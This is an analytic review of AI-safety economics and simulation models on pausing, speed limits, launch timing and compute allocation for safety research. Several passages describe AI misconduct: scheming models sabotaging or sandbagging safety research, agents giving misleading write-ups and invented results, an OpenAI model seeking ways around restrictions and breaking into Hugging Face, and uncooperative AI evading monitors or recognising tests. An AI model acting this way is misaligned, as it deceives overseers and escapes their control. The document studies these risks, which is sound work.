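Capability researchers can often tell whether a change worked by looking at a score. Carlsmith notes that some alignment research can be checked the same way, and that much of the rest resembles ordinary science, where people interpret experiments and test their interpretations with further experiments. He is fairly optimistic about automating both kinds. He worries more about conceptual work, such as judging whether an overall argument for a model's safety is sound, because people can check it only by thinking and arguing. He proposes automating the experimental work first and using it to develop better ways of checking the conceptual work.

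Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that automating alignment research could fail even if no model is scheming. Developers can't safely stage the situation that matters most, so they have to rely on substitutes, such as tests of honesty, and judge how much these reveal. They then have to combine many results whose errors may be related, for example because copies of one model produced them all. The overall conclusion could be badly wrong even if every study is correct within its stated uncertainty.

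AI mistakes may also be harder to catch than human ones. If training rewards research that looks right to people, the mistakes that remain will tend to be the ones people miss. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of an agent that names a file "scheming_test.py", revealing to the model being tested that it is in a test. A human researcher would be unlikely to do this. Later experiments expose such errors in most sciences, but in alignment a mistaken safety assessment could lead a company to release a dangerous model before anyone discovers the mistake.

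The experiments partly support this worry. Epoch AI's researchers had to check the agents' claims themselves because the agents' write-ups were misleading. But in the study by Kirgis and colleagues, AI reviewers found many of the flaws that human experts found, and the main agent caught all five cases in which its helpers had invented or misrepresented results. Checking may therefore be easier to automate than original research. However, both papers reviewed in the study were poor, so we can't tell from it whether the AI reviewers would have recognized a good one.

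Carlsmith is somewhat reassured that cheating and flattery also interfere with capability research, which gives companies strong commercial reasons to solve these problems. But companies could solve them well enough for coding and still lack a way to check whether a safety argument is sound.

Agents also speed up research less when each experiment takes longer. The agents tested by Chen and colleagues could try hundreds of ideas because each took about 30 minutes of training. Some serious failures may appear only after an agent has worked for days. An agent could run 144 half-hour experiments in a row in the time it takes to run one three-day experiment. Chen and colleagues therefore expect that alignment might improve more slowly than capability, where feedback is easier to get. Their agents also need a test to improve on, and nobody can write one for an unknown failure.

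OpenAI researchers' accounts of work on their newest model, GPT-6.2 Astra, also suggest that AI may be contributing ideas to capability research sooner than to safety research. According to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación* (2026), some of those who worked on the model's initial training developed ideas in conversation with Codex, and one credited Codex with key insights. Researchers in later training and safety monitoring said that people had come up with all the ideas they named. These accounts are weak evidence because they are only a few people's recollections.

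A scheming model could make the difference much larger by helping fully with capability research while sabotaging safety research or deliberately doing it badly. Developers might notice if a model did worse on safety tasks than on similar capability tasks, but only where they could judge the quality of both.

Even if AI models do safety research honestly and well, they might not have enough time. Suppose the range in which models are useful but not yet too dangerous covers three doublings of capability, and each doubling takes 4 months, so models cross the range in a year. If AI doubles the pace of capability growth, they cross it in 6 months. If safety research also speeds up twofold, a year's worth of work still gets done in that time, but if it speeds up only one and a half times, 9 months' worth gets done.

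Developers could make up some of the difference by assigning more people to safety. OpenAI reports that the working time it recorded on safety and alignment rose 77 percent between January and September 2026, the largest absolute increase of any of its major research areas. Developers could also stay in the range longer by slowing capability growth. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* examines this option. Carlsmith, who wrote it, works at Anthropic but speaks only for himself.

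## Learning by using a technology and learning by waiting

Slowing capability growth gives safety researchers more time, but the time is useful only if they can learn something during it. Economists distinguish learning by doing, which comes from scaling up a technology, from learning by waiting, which comes as time passes at a fixed scale. A chemical company learns by doing if it sells a new pesticide widely and birds start to die. It learns by waiting if it keeps the pesticide off the market while it finishes a long laboratory study. Going slowly is informative if information about AI's dangers comes mainly from waiting, but if it comes mainly from use, a pause postpones the benefits while people learn little.

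### When time alone brings information

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model an economy with many sectors, each of which uses either an old technology or a new one that improves faster. The new technology may be heading for a disaster, in which it turns out to have many harmful uses. If so, the disaster arrives at a constant rate λ, regardless of how many sectors have adopted the technology. Each adopting sector then suffers damage in proportion to the technology's power, and with probability η it can't switch back to the old one.

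Each year without a disaster makes it less likely that one is coming. In their numerical example, the chance starts at 20 percent, and a disaster that is coming takes 20 years on average to arrive. By Bayes' rule, the chance falls to about 8 percent after 20 quiet years and 3 percent after 40. If μ is the current chance, a sector should adopt the technology when

gain from using it now > μ · λ · η · (lasting loss if the sector is stuck with it)

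Sectors where the damage would be smallest pass this test first, and the others follow as μ falls. In the example, half of the sectors can't switch back, and the damage ranges from one to five times what a sector produces. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the old technology improves by 2 percent a year and the new one by 2.6 percent, and almost 60 years if the new one improves by 3.8 percent.

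A better technology can spread more slowly because the damage grows with the technology's power, and when most of the benefits lie far in the future, a short delay loses relatively little. The effect is strongest in the most dangerous sectors. In the safest sector, the formula instead implies adopting the faster-improving technology sooner, after about 9 years, compared with about 18 for the slower one. Part of the delay comes from assuming that the new technology starts out no better than the old one, so early adopters gain almost nothing.

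This conclusion depends on the potential damage being large. If the damage is smaller than what the technology produces, adoption should still be gradual, but faster improvement in the technology then favors faster adoption. Acemoglu and Lensman also say that faster adoption could be best if regulation can prevent misuse, and that society might want to experiment in a few sectors if early use reveals dangers. Unregulated firms adopt too early because they bear only part of the damage. Barring the most dangerous sectors from using the technology until a disaster looks unlikely would improve the outcome.

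In this model, the technology improves at the same rate however slowly people adopt it, so the results concern how fast to give AI important work, not how fast to develop it. Acemoglu and Lensman also assume that people would discover the danger even if nobody used the technology, on the grounds that people can recognize many misuses without widespread adoption. That is true of some AI dangers, since a laboratory can test whether an AI model can explain how to make a weapon. But OpenAI's tests did not reveal that its long-running model would look for ways around restrictions. OpenAI discovered this when a limited number of employees used the model.

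### When only use reveals the harm

Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, makes the opposite assumption, that harms are discovered through use. A planner chooses how widely to adopt AI in each of two periods. Full adoption brings a benefit b in each period and, if AI is harmful, a larger damage d. The planner starts with a probability μ that AI is harmful. If it is, the chance of finding out during the first period equals the share of full adoption, rising from zero with no adoption to certainty with full adoption.

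Suppose the benefit is 1, the damage is 3, and the planner values the second period at 90 percent of the first. Without learning, the planner should adopt AI only if μ is below one third. At 40 percent, adoption loses 0.2 on average in the first period (1 − 0.4 × 3). But if the planner can withdraw AI on discovering harm, there is a 60 percent chance of a safe second period, which is worth 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54. The trial gains 0.34 overall. With δ for the weight on the second period, a full trial is worthwhile as long as

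μ < (1 + δ)b / (d + δb)

which is about 49 percent in the example.

If the planner can't reverse adoption, discovering harm is less useful, because the damage continues. The table shows how widely the planner should adopt AI in the first period. It uses the payoff formulas in Gans's 2024 manuscript instead of the thresholds printed there, because some of those thresholds are wrong.

| Chance that AI is harmful | No learning | Learning by doing, reversible | Learning by doing, irreversible |
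|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | full | full | full |
| 25% | full | full | 78% |
| 35% | none | full | 46% |
| 40% | none | full | none |
| 50% | none | none | none |

In Gans's model, a planner who thinks there is a 25 percent chance of harm should hold back a little when adoption is irreversible, because a smaller trial does less permanent damage. At 35 percent, a planner who would otherwise reject AI should still try it at about half scale. Learning by waiting, which Gans calls lab learning, never favors faster adoption. It doesn't change first-period adoption if adoption is reversible, and it can favor delay if irreversible.

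*Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, Economic Policy's summary of Gans's work, lists misinformation, disruption to education and the replacement of workers as harms that are hard to assess without real use. The argument is persuasive for these harms. A pause to study how chatbots affect schools would produce little evidence if no school used them.

The argument is much weaker for catastrophes. Gans's planner always reaches the second period, but nobody would learn anything from a first period that ended in extinction. The argument also requires that use reveal the harm. At μ = 40 percent, the reversible trial is not worthwhile if full adoption would expose a harmful AI less than about 53 percent of the time. A scheming model might behave well throughout the trial, and the planner would then adopt it fully with more confidence.

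Gans also assumes that the chance of discovery grows in proportion to use. If a small trial instead reveals almost as much as a large one, the planner has little reason to hurry. OpenAI's experience with its long-running model suggests that small trials sometimes do reveal that much. In *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (2024), Gans accepts that AI's unintended consequences will probably be hard to reverse, and he recommends more small-scale experiments instead of a pause. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, propose a similar procedure. A regulator first either allows immediate release or requires testing in a restricted setting, then uses any test results to decide between release and withdrawal.

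### A speed limit that responds to evidence

People learn about AI in both ways at once. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) combines them in a grid of time and the technology's level, meaning how far a firm has developed or deployed it. A firm learns by doing as it raises the level and by waiting as time passes. A firm at level 8 in year 1 and a firm at level 2 in year 6 know different things, and neither necessarily knows more. Even their combined knowledge could miss a side effect that appears only after years at level 8.

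The technology is either good or bad for society, and the effect grows with the technology's level. The firm can raise the level but never lower it. It is more willing to take risks than society would be, because it captures a large share of the gains or bears only part of the harm. The firm may know more than the regulator, who doesn't know how much more or exactly what the firm wants.

Under an adaptive speed limit, the regulator sets a maximum level for each date based on the evidence so far. For example, the limit might be level 10 this year, then rise to 20 next year if serious incidents at level 10 were rare and stay at 10 otherwise. The firm can always go more slowly. Despite its name, the limit caps the level rather than the rate of increase, so a firm that has stayed well below it may catch up in one jump.

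The regulator finds the ceiling by working out the path it would choose if it controlled the technology itself and had only its own information. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove in their first theorem that no other rule, including any tax, guarantees society a better result in the worst case. The worst case covers every way the firm might learn and every preference that makes the firm more willing to gamble than society is.

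If the firm knows nothing that the regulator doesn't, the regulator can't improve on its own preferred path. If the firm does know more and chooses to stay below the ceiling, society benefits from its caution, because the firm is more willing to take risks than the regulator and still thought it better to wait. Most of the paper is a proof that this holds over many periods.

The second theorem concerns whether the regulator will want to keep the rule. Other rules may offer the same guarantee at the start, but the regulator could later find a replacement that is at least as good in every case and better in some. If the technology has a finite number of levels, only the adaptive speed limit both offers the guarantee and never has this problem. This is useful in practice because a firm that expects a rule to change may act to influence the change.

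Neither theorem determines what the limit should be. To calculate it, a regulator would need to know the benefits and harms at each level, the initial chance that the technology is bad, and how much people learn from each kind of experience. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open where to set limits, who should set them and how to enforce them. In June 2026, shortly before OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed their models' break-ins, they wrote that the 2023 call for a six-month pause now looked premature, because more powerful systems had not caused significant harm and people had learned a lot from scaling.

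The guarantee also requires a single firm that is more willing to take risks than society is. If the firm is more cautious than society, perhaps because it fears lawsuits, its slowness could deprive people of benefits. If there are several firms or countries, limiting one may let another take the lead.

### The simplest timing rule

A much simpler model does produce a number. Suppose people will launch a powerful AI system once. If the launch succeeds, the system protects humanity from all other dangers, and if it fails, humanity dies out. Until then, other dangers could destroy humanity at a rate of m a year, which is a state hazard. The launch itself carries a risk p, a step hazard that starts at p₀ and falls at a rate k as safety research advances. If people launch at time t, humanity's chance of survival is

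exp(−mt) · (1 − p), where p = p₀ · exp(−kt)

Waiting slightly longer costs m(1 − p) per unit of time, because another danger may strike before a launch that would have succeeded. It gains kp, because the launch becomes safer. The best moment is when the two are equal:

kp = m(1 − p), so p = m / (m + k)

If m is 1 percent a year and k is 20 percent, safety research halves the launch risk about every three and a half years, and people should launch when the risk has fallen to 0.01/0.21, or 4.8 percent. If the risk starts at 20 percent, that takes about 7.2 years. Launching at that point gives humanity an 89 percent chance of survival, compared with 80 percent if people launch immediately and 85 percent if they wait 15 years.

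The optimal wait is longest when safety research advances at a moderate pace. If k is below 4 percent, the acceptable risk is above 20 percent, so people should launch at once. If k is around 12 percent, they should wait about 8 years, and if it is 100 percent, the risk falls so quickly that 3 years is enough.

The answer also depends on whose survival m describes. A government that thinks its enemies have a 5 percent chance of destroying it each year would accept a launch risk of 0.05/0.25, or 20 percent. In the example, that government would launch immediately, while someone concerned with humanity as a whole would wait 7 years.

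In this model, all learning is learning by waiting, because k doesn't depend on building or using anything. If researchers could learn only from stronger systems, k would drop to zero during a pause, and waiting would add danger for no benefit. The single launch is also a simplification, because AI models already in use contribute to m.

### When to launch superintelligence

Bostrom (2026) develops this kind of model further in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, but measures outcomes by the lifespans of people alive today. He compares superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease. People now have about 40 years left on average. He assumes that a successful launch would keep everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, for a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the only choice were to launch now or never, launching would raise life expectancy as long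 as the risk of killing everyone was below 97 percent. If success added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33 percent.

When people can also choose to wait, they should launch once the risk has fallen to

(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

where m₀ is today's death rate of 1/40 a year, m₁ is the later rate of 1/1,400, and r is the rate at which the launch risk falls. This closely resembles the survival rule, with ordinary deaths in place of threats to humanity. The table gives the best waiting times in Bostrom's basic model and the highest risk at which his formula favors launching.

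| Yearly fall in launch risk | Wait if the risk starts at 20% | Wait if the risk starts at 50% | Highest acceptable risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | none | none | 69% |
| 10% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 19% |
| 50% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 3.4% |
| 90% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.0% |
| 99% | 10 months | 12 months | 0.5% |

Very fast safety progress favors an early launch because the system soon becomes safe. Very slow progress also favors an early launch, even though the system is still dangerous, because many people would die before it became much safer.

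Bostrom then drops the assumption that safety improves at a constant rate. Before AGI exists, researchers can study only its weaker predecessors. Once AGI exists but is not yet widely deployed, they can study the real system and use it to help with the research. He expects this to produce a burst of progress, which he calls a "safety windfall", followed by diminishing returns. In his scenarios, the launch risk falls at a yearly rate of 70 percent for 0.3 years and then 25 percent for a year, which cuts it by almost half in 16 months. Progress then slows to 5 or 10 percent a year for five years and 2 percent a year after that.

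Bostrom concludes that the best pause is usually short and comes after AGI has been built. In one scenario, AGI is five years away and the risk of launching it falls by 5 percent a year until then. If the risk is 20 percent today, the best pause is about 9 months, and if it is 50 percent, the best pause is 1.3 years. If people could also speed up the development of AGI, the best plan in both cases would be to reach it as soon as possible and then pause for 1.3 years.

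The windfall combines learning by use with learning by waiting, because researchers have to reach a high level of capability and then spend time there. When Koh and Sanguanmoo extend their model to include safety research, they make the less hopeful assumption that harms are at least as hard to mitigate at a higher level as at a lower one. This assumption favors doing the safety work earlier.

### Launching when the tests allow it

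In another version, Bostrom separates making a system safer from finding out how safe it is. When AGI arrives, its launch risk is unknown and equally likely to be 1, 5, 20, 50, 80, 95 or 99 percent. Researchers test the system each time their work has cut the risk by another 20 percent. A system with risk r fails a test with probability r, so the tests are good at detecting very dangerous systems but poor at distinguishing a 10 percent risk from a 20 percent one.

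By the first test, safety work has lowered the average risk from 50 to 40 percent. A pass then lowers the estimate to 24 percent, and a failure raises it to 64 percent. When results are this informative, fixing a launch date in advance is no longer the best plan, and it is better to decide beforehand which results would justify a launch and which would justify more work.

In one of Bostrom's scenarios, such a policy lengthens the average wait from 3.9 to 5.1 years and lowers the average launch risk from 22.9 to 20.6 percent. In another, it shortens the wait from 6.3 to 4.2 years and raises the risk from 15.4 to 16.9 percent. Both changes are improvements by Bostrom's standard, because the policy delays systems that keep failing and releases those that keep passing.

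Bostrom notes that tests are useful only if decision-makers are willing and able to act on the results. The results also have to reflect a system's actual risk. In his model, a system with a 95 percent launch risk fails 95 percent of its tests. If dangerous systems could recognize tests and pass them, a policy that allowed earlier launches after passed tests would launch those systems early. A fixed delay would then be safer because it would give researchers time to reduce the risk.

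### Whose lives count, and how fast risk falls

The most controversial choice in Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* is to count only the interests of people who already exist. In *Full speed ahead!*, Haggstrom objects that many people, including himself, care about future generations, and that Bostrom's earlier work made the far future central. Bostrom leaves this perspective for later work, and a note at the start of the paper's online version admits that he might never do that work. Haggstrom thinks Bostrom is still responsible for what he chooses to publish first, because policymakers could use it to justify rushing ahead.

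The choice of aim can change the best waiting time by decades. Suppose the launch risk starts at 20 percent and falls by 10 percent a year. In Bostrom's model, the best wait is 8 months. If the aim is instead for humanity to survive, and other dangers would destroy it at a rate of 0.1 percent a year, the best wait under the simple survival rule is 29 years. If the risk falls by only 1 percent a year, the best choice is to launch at once in Bostrom's model and to wait 79 years under the survival rule. So the claim that slow safety progress favors an early launch depends heavily on counting ordinary deaths as the harm of delay.

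Haggstrom also objects that Bostrom says nothing about consent. Haggstrom would want at least a solid majority of the world's population to agree before anyone took such a risk. The surgery analogy strengthens this objection, because a patient normally decides whether to have an operation, while a few companies or governments could launch superintelligence on everyone's behalf. Haggstrom thinks most people would not accept even a 1 percent chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in exchange for a thousand-year life.

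These are good reasons not to treat Bostrom's waiting times as advice, but delay still does the harm he identifies. About 170,000 people die every day, and a standard that gave no weight to delay would leave those deaths out. Bostrom also says that the models don't support any particular policy on their own and that a badly designed pause could do more harm than good.

A separate weakness is that the assumed rates are guesses, and the results are very sensitive to them. If the risk starts at 50 percent, the best wait is zero when the risk falls by 1 percent a year, but more than nine years when it falls by 10 percent a year. Other assumptions matter as much. With a 50 percent risk and no safety progress, Bostrom's basic model favors launching immediately, but valuing each future year 3 percent less than the one before makes it favor never launching.

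The size of the windfall is also a guess. Capable models can help with safety research, but they are becoming harder to monitor, so having the real system might help less than Bostrom expects.

Rushing to AGI and then pausing also requires the finished system to be fairly safe to keep and study. Bostrom's main models place the AI risk at launch. He also considers a version where the general death rate doubles once AGI exists, and finds that this shortens the best pause. But OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an evaluation. If a much stronger system could do serious damage while researchers studied it, they would have to do more of the safety work before building it.

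## Simulations of safety knowledge and hazard growing together

Bostrom had to assume a rate at which launch risk falls. In several models from 2026, that rate instead depends on how people divide computing power or labor between making AI more capable and making it safer. Simulating danger and protection together shows how each affects the other, but most of the numbers in these models are still guesses.

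### Two curves from one supply of computing power

In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan models a developer that divides its computing power among customers, capability research and safety research. Capability, F, is 0 when AI can fully automate software engineering and 1 when it outperforms top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. It grows at the rate

dF/dt = φ(F) · √(xK)

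K is the total computing power, x is the share that goes to capability research, and φ(F) is the productivity of research that uses a model of capability F. In the main scenario, K doubles every 6 months, and φ rises tenfold from start to finish because stronger models speed up research.

Safety knowledge, S, grows each month at the rate

dS/dt = 0.086 · a · (½ + ½ · √(s/0.05))

Safety research receives a share s of computing power, normally 5 percent. Its productivity, a, equals 1 in the main scenario. At these values, a month of research lowers all later hazard by 8.3 percent. Half of this learning comes from developers studying models in use, which needs no dedicated computing power. The other half has diminishing returns, so giving safety research all the computing power makes learning only 2.7 times as fast.

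The hazard follows the basic equation. The state hazard rises with capability, and the step hazard also depends on how fast capability is growing.

At full speed, the developer gives half of its computing power to capability research and 5 percent to safety research, and F reaches 1 after 18 months. Capability grows slowly at first, then covers the upper half of its range in the last 3 months. Safety research continues throughout, but the monthly hazard still rises from 0.005 to 1.2, and three quarters of the cumulative hazard accumulates in those last 3 months. The probability of catastrophe over the whole period is 75 percent.

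### Keeping the hazard below a ceiling

Suppose a regulator promises to keep the hazard below 0.049 a month and to delay no capability milestone by more than 12 months, so that a rival can't take the lead. Without any safety knowledge, the final model's state hazard would be about 57 times this ceiling, so it must be halved 5.8 times. If the developer devotes all its computing power to safety research, each halving takes 2.9 months, so it needs at least 17.2 months. It has 30 months, the usual 18 plus the 12-month delay. If a were below 0.57, the minimum would exceed 30 months and no policy could keep both promises.

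That minimum leaves no computing power for developing AI, so Gan also tests a plan a developer could carry out. For 12 months, the developer puts all its computing power into safety research and holds capability constant. Computing power quadruples in that time, so the developer can then repeat the full-speed development path, a year late, with an eighth of its computing power instead of half, and give the rest to safety research. The plan must also cover step hazard, which takes one more halving.

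This plan keeps both promises if productivity, a, is at least 0.69. When a is 0.69, the plan carries an 8 percent risk of catastrophe. Full speed would carry a 75 percent risk if a were 1 and a 94 percent risk if a were 0.5, so at 0.69 the plan lowers the risk by more than 67 percentage points. However, the plan would leave customers without service for 30 months.

Nobody has measured the productivity of safety research, so Gan infers it from the AI Futures Project's judgment that government risk limits would cut the probability of catastrophe from 75 to about 40 percent. He assumes that the limits would work like a 12-month pause at the start, then calculates how productive safety research must be for the pause to have that effect. The model's optimistic estimate of that productivity therefore comes from one of its inputs, the AI Futures Project's judgment. If the project had expected a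 fall to only 60 percent, refitting the model with the same ceiling would give a minimum learning time of more than 31 months, and no policy could meet both promises.

The minimum learning time is more sensitive to mistakes about the productivity of safety research than to mistakes about the danger of the final model. It equals the logarithm of the required reduction in hazard, divided by the fastest rate of learning. It would rise from 17 months to 27 if the final model were ten times as dangerous as Gan assumes, or to 34 if safety research were half as productive.

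### When a pause helps

Each month of a pause adds knowledge that reduces all the hazard still ahead, but the current model remains dangerous in the meantime. The net saving is

(knowledge gained in the month) × (hazard still ahead) − (hazard of standing still)

At the start of Gan's scenario, with the normal share for safety research, this is 0.086 × 1.386 − 0.002, or about 0.117 of cumulative hazard. After month 16 it is negative, because the current model is already very dangerous and little hazard remains for new knowledge to reduce.

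This favors an early pause, whereas Bostrom prefers one after AGI exists. Gan tests which assumptions would favor starting a 12-month pause later. If rising AI capability makes safety research three times as productive, starting at once is still best. If half of the safety knowledge stops applying by the end of development, the best start is month 2, with almost no gain from waiting. Among these cases, waiting noticeably lowers the final risk only when both assumptions hold. The best start is then month 9, and the risk is 27 percent instead of 30.

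Poor transfer also makes it harder to stay within the ceiling. If half the knowledge is lost, the plan of learning first works only if a is at least 1.07, so it fails at the productivity Gan assumes.

Slowing down to stay below a hazard ceiling can increase total risk. In a version of the model that keeps the full-speed risk at 75 percent, Gan sets a to 0.25 and has the developer slow down whenever the hazard would exceed the ceiling. Some milestones then arrive 52 months late, and total risk rises to 95 percent because the lower monthly hazard adds up over many more months.

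### Where the computing power should come from

In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) uses the same equations to ask where the computing power for safety research should come from. Taking it from customers doesn't change when each capability arrives. Taking it from capability research gives safety researchers more time before each capability arrives, but people are also exposed to each model for longer, and customers have to wait for better ones.

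In the main example, taking computing power from capability research reduces the hazard 25 percent more than taking the same amount from customers, but it delays the end of development, when capability research no longer needs its computing power. If customers would then get more than 63.5 percent of the total, they lose so much from the delay that it is better to take the computing power from them now. Below that share, it is better to take it from capability research.

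Gan limits customers' losses to 11.5 percent of the services they would receive during the 18 months. Within that limit, giving safety research a constant 14.8 percent of computing power cuts the risk from 75 to 58 percent without delaying any capability. Giving it more than a third at the start and less later cuts the risk to 51 percent with the same loss to customers. This works better because knowledge gained early protects against more of the danger, and customers lose less when models are weaker and computing power is scarcer. If the full-speed risk is 25 percent instead of 75, the same approach cuts it to 14 percent.

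The best source of computing power depends on facts that are changing quickly. Gan assumes that capability research normally uses half of all computing power. If its share exceeds 64 percent, capability research becomes the better source, however much computing power customers could use later. Anthropic's financial filing implies that at least 73 percent of its spending on computing power in the first half of 2026 went to something other than paying customers. That figure includes free users and internal work, so capability research's share could be below 64 percent.

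The advantage of slowing capability research also depends on a. When a is below about 0.16, slowing this research reduces the hazard less than taking the same computing power from customers does.

### Cooperative and uncooperative AI labor

In both of Gan's papers, safety research always adds to protection. But as AI does more of the work of building AI, some of that work may weaken oversight. A 2026 model by EleutherAI, a nonprofit AI research group, divides this work into cooperative labor, which makes the next generation of AI more cooperative, and uncooperative labor, which makes it more likely to misbehave. Uncooperative labor is also defined as work that a sufficiently thorough later audit would flag as misbehavior.

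Each pool reproduces itself. Cooperative AI and people also produce some uncooperative labor by accident, which EleutherAI calls leakage and estimates at 6.2 percent of what they produce. Nothing leaks the other way. Detection methods cover a share of the misbehavior equal to

m / (m + e)

The stock m is the set of methods for detecting and fixing misbehavior, and people and cooperative AI add to it. The stock e is the set of ways to fail that these methods do not cover. It grows with automation because more AI labor creates new places for problems to arise, and uncooperative AI adds to it by finding ways to avoid detection. The covered share starts at 50 percent, but only 28 percent of all misbehavior is both covered and fixed, because developers have not yet fixed everything they have found.

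In the central case, the uncooperative share of AI labor rises from 5 percent to about 25 percent. At first, people contribute five times as much labor as AI, so uncooperative AI labor has little influence on what comes next. Its influence is much greater once AI does nearly all the work.

The pool's share settles at 25 percent because, at that level, uncooperative labor also makes up 25 percent of new production. Each unit of AI labor then produces about 0.05 of new uncooperative labor through leakage (0.062 × 0.75) and 0.25 through the pool's own reproduction. The covered share has fallen to 34 percent by then, and fixes stop only 19 percent of this 0.30, so 0.24 gets through. Total production is about 0.96, because developers discard some of the work they catch, and 0.24 divided by 0.96 is 25 percent. If the covered share had stayed at 50 percent, the pool would have settled at about 16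 percent, so weaker detection accounts for the rise from there to 25 percent.

EleutherAI treats an uncooperative share above 10 percent as high risk and calls that threshold somewhat arbitrary. The central path crosses it when AI labor is about ten times human labor, roughly 1.4 years after the two are equal. The share is not a probability of catastrophe, and the model has no hazard rate that would convert one into the other. Any one of these changes would keep the share below 10 percent:

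| What changes | Size of the change needed |
|---|---|
| Leakage | about half the central estimate |
| Reproduction of uncooperative labor | about 30 percent less effective than that of cooperative labor |
| Monitoring effort | about 3 times as much |
| Rate of fixing known problems | about 6 times as fast |

Even an extremely high rate of fixing leaves the share at about 8 percent, because developers can fix only what they have found. Reducing today's uncooperative share does not change the long-run result, because the pool grows back to the same level.

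The central estimate depends most on the assumption that all the misbehavior observed today propagates itself. EleutherAI acknowledges that this is not true now but expects it to become more true. If only a tenth of misbehavior reproduced itself, the uncooperative share would end at around 1.5 percent instead of 25 percent. The model may also understate the danger because it keeps the rates of leakage and reproduction constant. When an exploratory test let these rates fluctuate, the proportion of simulated futures that stayed below 10 percent fell from 35 percent to between 20 and 29 percent.

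### How much warning observed misbehavior gives

EleutherAI ran the model hundreds of times, varying seven uncertain inputs. Before any observations, a future has a 35 percent chance of staying below the 10 percent threshold. The table shows how that chance changes depending on how observed misbehavior compares with today's level of about 2.5 percent.

| When people check | Observed rate at or below today's | Observed rate above today's |
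|---|---|---|
| AI labor equals human labor | 60% | 29% |
| AI labor is five times human labor | 79% | 22% |

The two outcomes have to average 35 percent, so only about one future in five gives the reassuring result at the first check, and 40 percent of those futures still end badly. For every good path in the sample, EleutherAI found a bad one whose observed misbehavior stayed within 2 percentage points of the good path's indefinitely. Low observed misbehavior therefore can't establish that development is on a safe path, but an observed rate above 10 percent would show directly that the true rate is too high.

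Sudden drops in AI cooperation are easier to notice than gradual ones. If a new generation of AI is much less cooperative, observed misbehavior rises at first, because uncooperative AI needs time to develop ways around the monitors. A gradual decline in cooperation can weaken detection while it is happening and leave no clear sign.

One of the model's predictions is that as monitoring improves, newer audits will find more misbehavior in the same old models. This prediction has weak support. EleutherAI compared the scores in successive Anthropic reports, which used newer versions of the Petri auditing tool, and found that the scores of unchanged models tended to get worse. However, any theory in which audits improve would predict this. Stricter grading could also be part of the explanation, because Anthropic changed the AI models that grade the audits.

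A more demanding prediction is that scores for old models will eventually stop getting worse if researchers test them only on the kinds of work those models did at the time. That would suggest that later audits were finding nearly all of the old misbehavior, and researchers could then estimate how much the original audits had missed. EleutherAI recommends preserving old models, audits and records of AI development work to make this possible. It also expects observed misbehavior to start rising faster as AI takes over more of the work, unless developers put more effort into preventing it.

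### Where safety costs the most

Gan assumes that danger ends once AI outperforms top human experts, perhaps because an AI that is still under control can help align its successors. Owen Cotton-Barratt suspects that the hardest period comes later. In *Safety tax functions* (2024), he treats the investment needed to keep a technology safe as a "safety tax" that varies with the technology's power. Some people think of alignment as a problem to solve once, after which the tax falls away, while others expect to spend a constant share of resources on safety forever. He treats both views as special cases of one curve.

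In a follow-up, *AI safety tax dynamics* (2024), he argues that the tax for preventing an existential catastrophe is highest when AI is mildly to moderately superintelligent. Systems about as smart as humans would struggle to build an independent power base or run a secret research laboratory. By the time AI is strongly superintelligent, people and earlier AI systems will probably have worked out much of the theory of aligning it. In between, AI could be dangerous enough to need expensive safeguards before anyone has good methods for aligning it.

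AI may also change the curve itself. The tax rises if AI automates capability research well before safety research, and falls if the order is reversed. Cotton-Barratt expects the gap between fields to be widest in the middle period, when AI may be superhuman at some kinds of research and much weaker at others. He thinks capability research is more likely to be ahead. AI might also help companies and governments coordinate, which would make a high tax easier to manage if the help came before the tax peaked.

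He presents the curve as a rough picture and is not very confident in it. If he is right, Gan's simulation stops before the worst period. His argument is weakest where it predicts the later decline, because there it assumes that methods developed for moderately superintelligent systems will still work on stronger ones.

A high safety tax might apply to only a few tasks. *Can the safety tax be highly concentrated* (2026) proposes reserving expensive, specialized agents for tasks that carry catastrophic risk, which make up less than 1 percent of the total. If these agents cost 20 times as much and did 1 percent of the work, the total cost would rise by 19 percent. But this works only if developers can tell in advance which tasks are dangerous.

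### What depends on the equations and what depends on the inputs

The models differ in what drives each curve and in how much evidence supports the parameter that matters most.

| Model | What increases danger | What increases protection | Deciding parameter | Where its value came from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gan, ceilings and deadlines | Greater capability and faster progress | Safety research, depending on its share of computing power | Productivity of safety research | Inferred from the AI Futures Project's judgments |
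| Gan, allocation of computing power | The same | The same, at the expense of customers or capability research | Share of computing power customers can use after development ends | Assumed, with main cases of 45 and 95 percent |
| EleutherAI | Leakage, self-propagation and new ways to fail | Detection and repair by people and cooperative AI | Leakage and self-propagation | Leakage inferred from observed misbehavior and a guess that monitors see half of it; self-propagation assumed equal for both pools |
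| Cotton-Barratt | Greater capability | Investment in safety and automated safety research | Whether AI automates capability or safety research sooner | No numerical estimate |

Some of Gan's conclusions hold for any inputs that satisfy his equations. For example, a regulator can't promise both a strict hazard ceiling and a deadline without ruling out the possibility that safety research productivity is very low. Koh and Sanguanmoo's adaptive speed limit does not avoid this problem, because it gives the best available guarantee but does not establish how strict a limit is achievable. Under Gan's equations, slower development also adds risk if researchers learn nothing from the extra time, provided that computing power does not build up during a pause and speed up later progress.

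The percentages depend on the inputs, though some are more stable than others. Gan's productivity thresholds of 0.57 and 0.69 stay the same if the full-speed risk is 5 percent instead of 75 percent, as long as the regulator tightens the ceiling in proportion. If full-speed development takes 36 months instead of 18, the thresholds fall to 0.50 and 0.59, but customers under the plan with the lower threshold lose the equivalent of 43 percent of five years of services, up from 13 percent.

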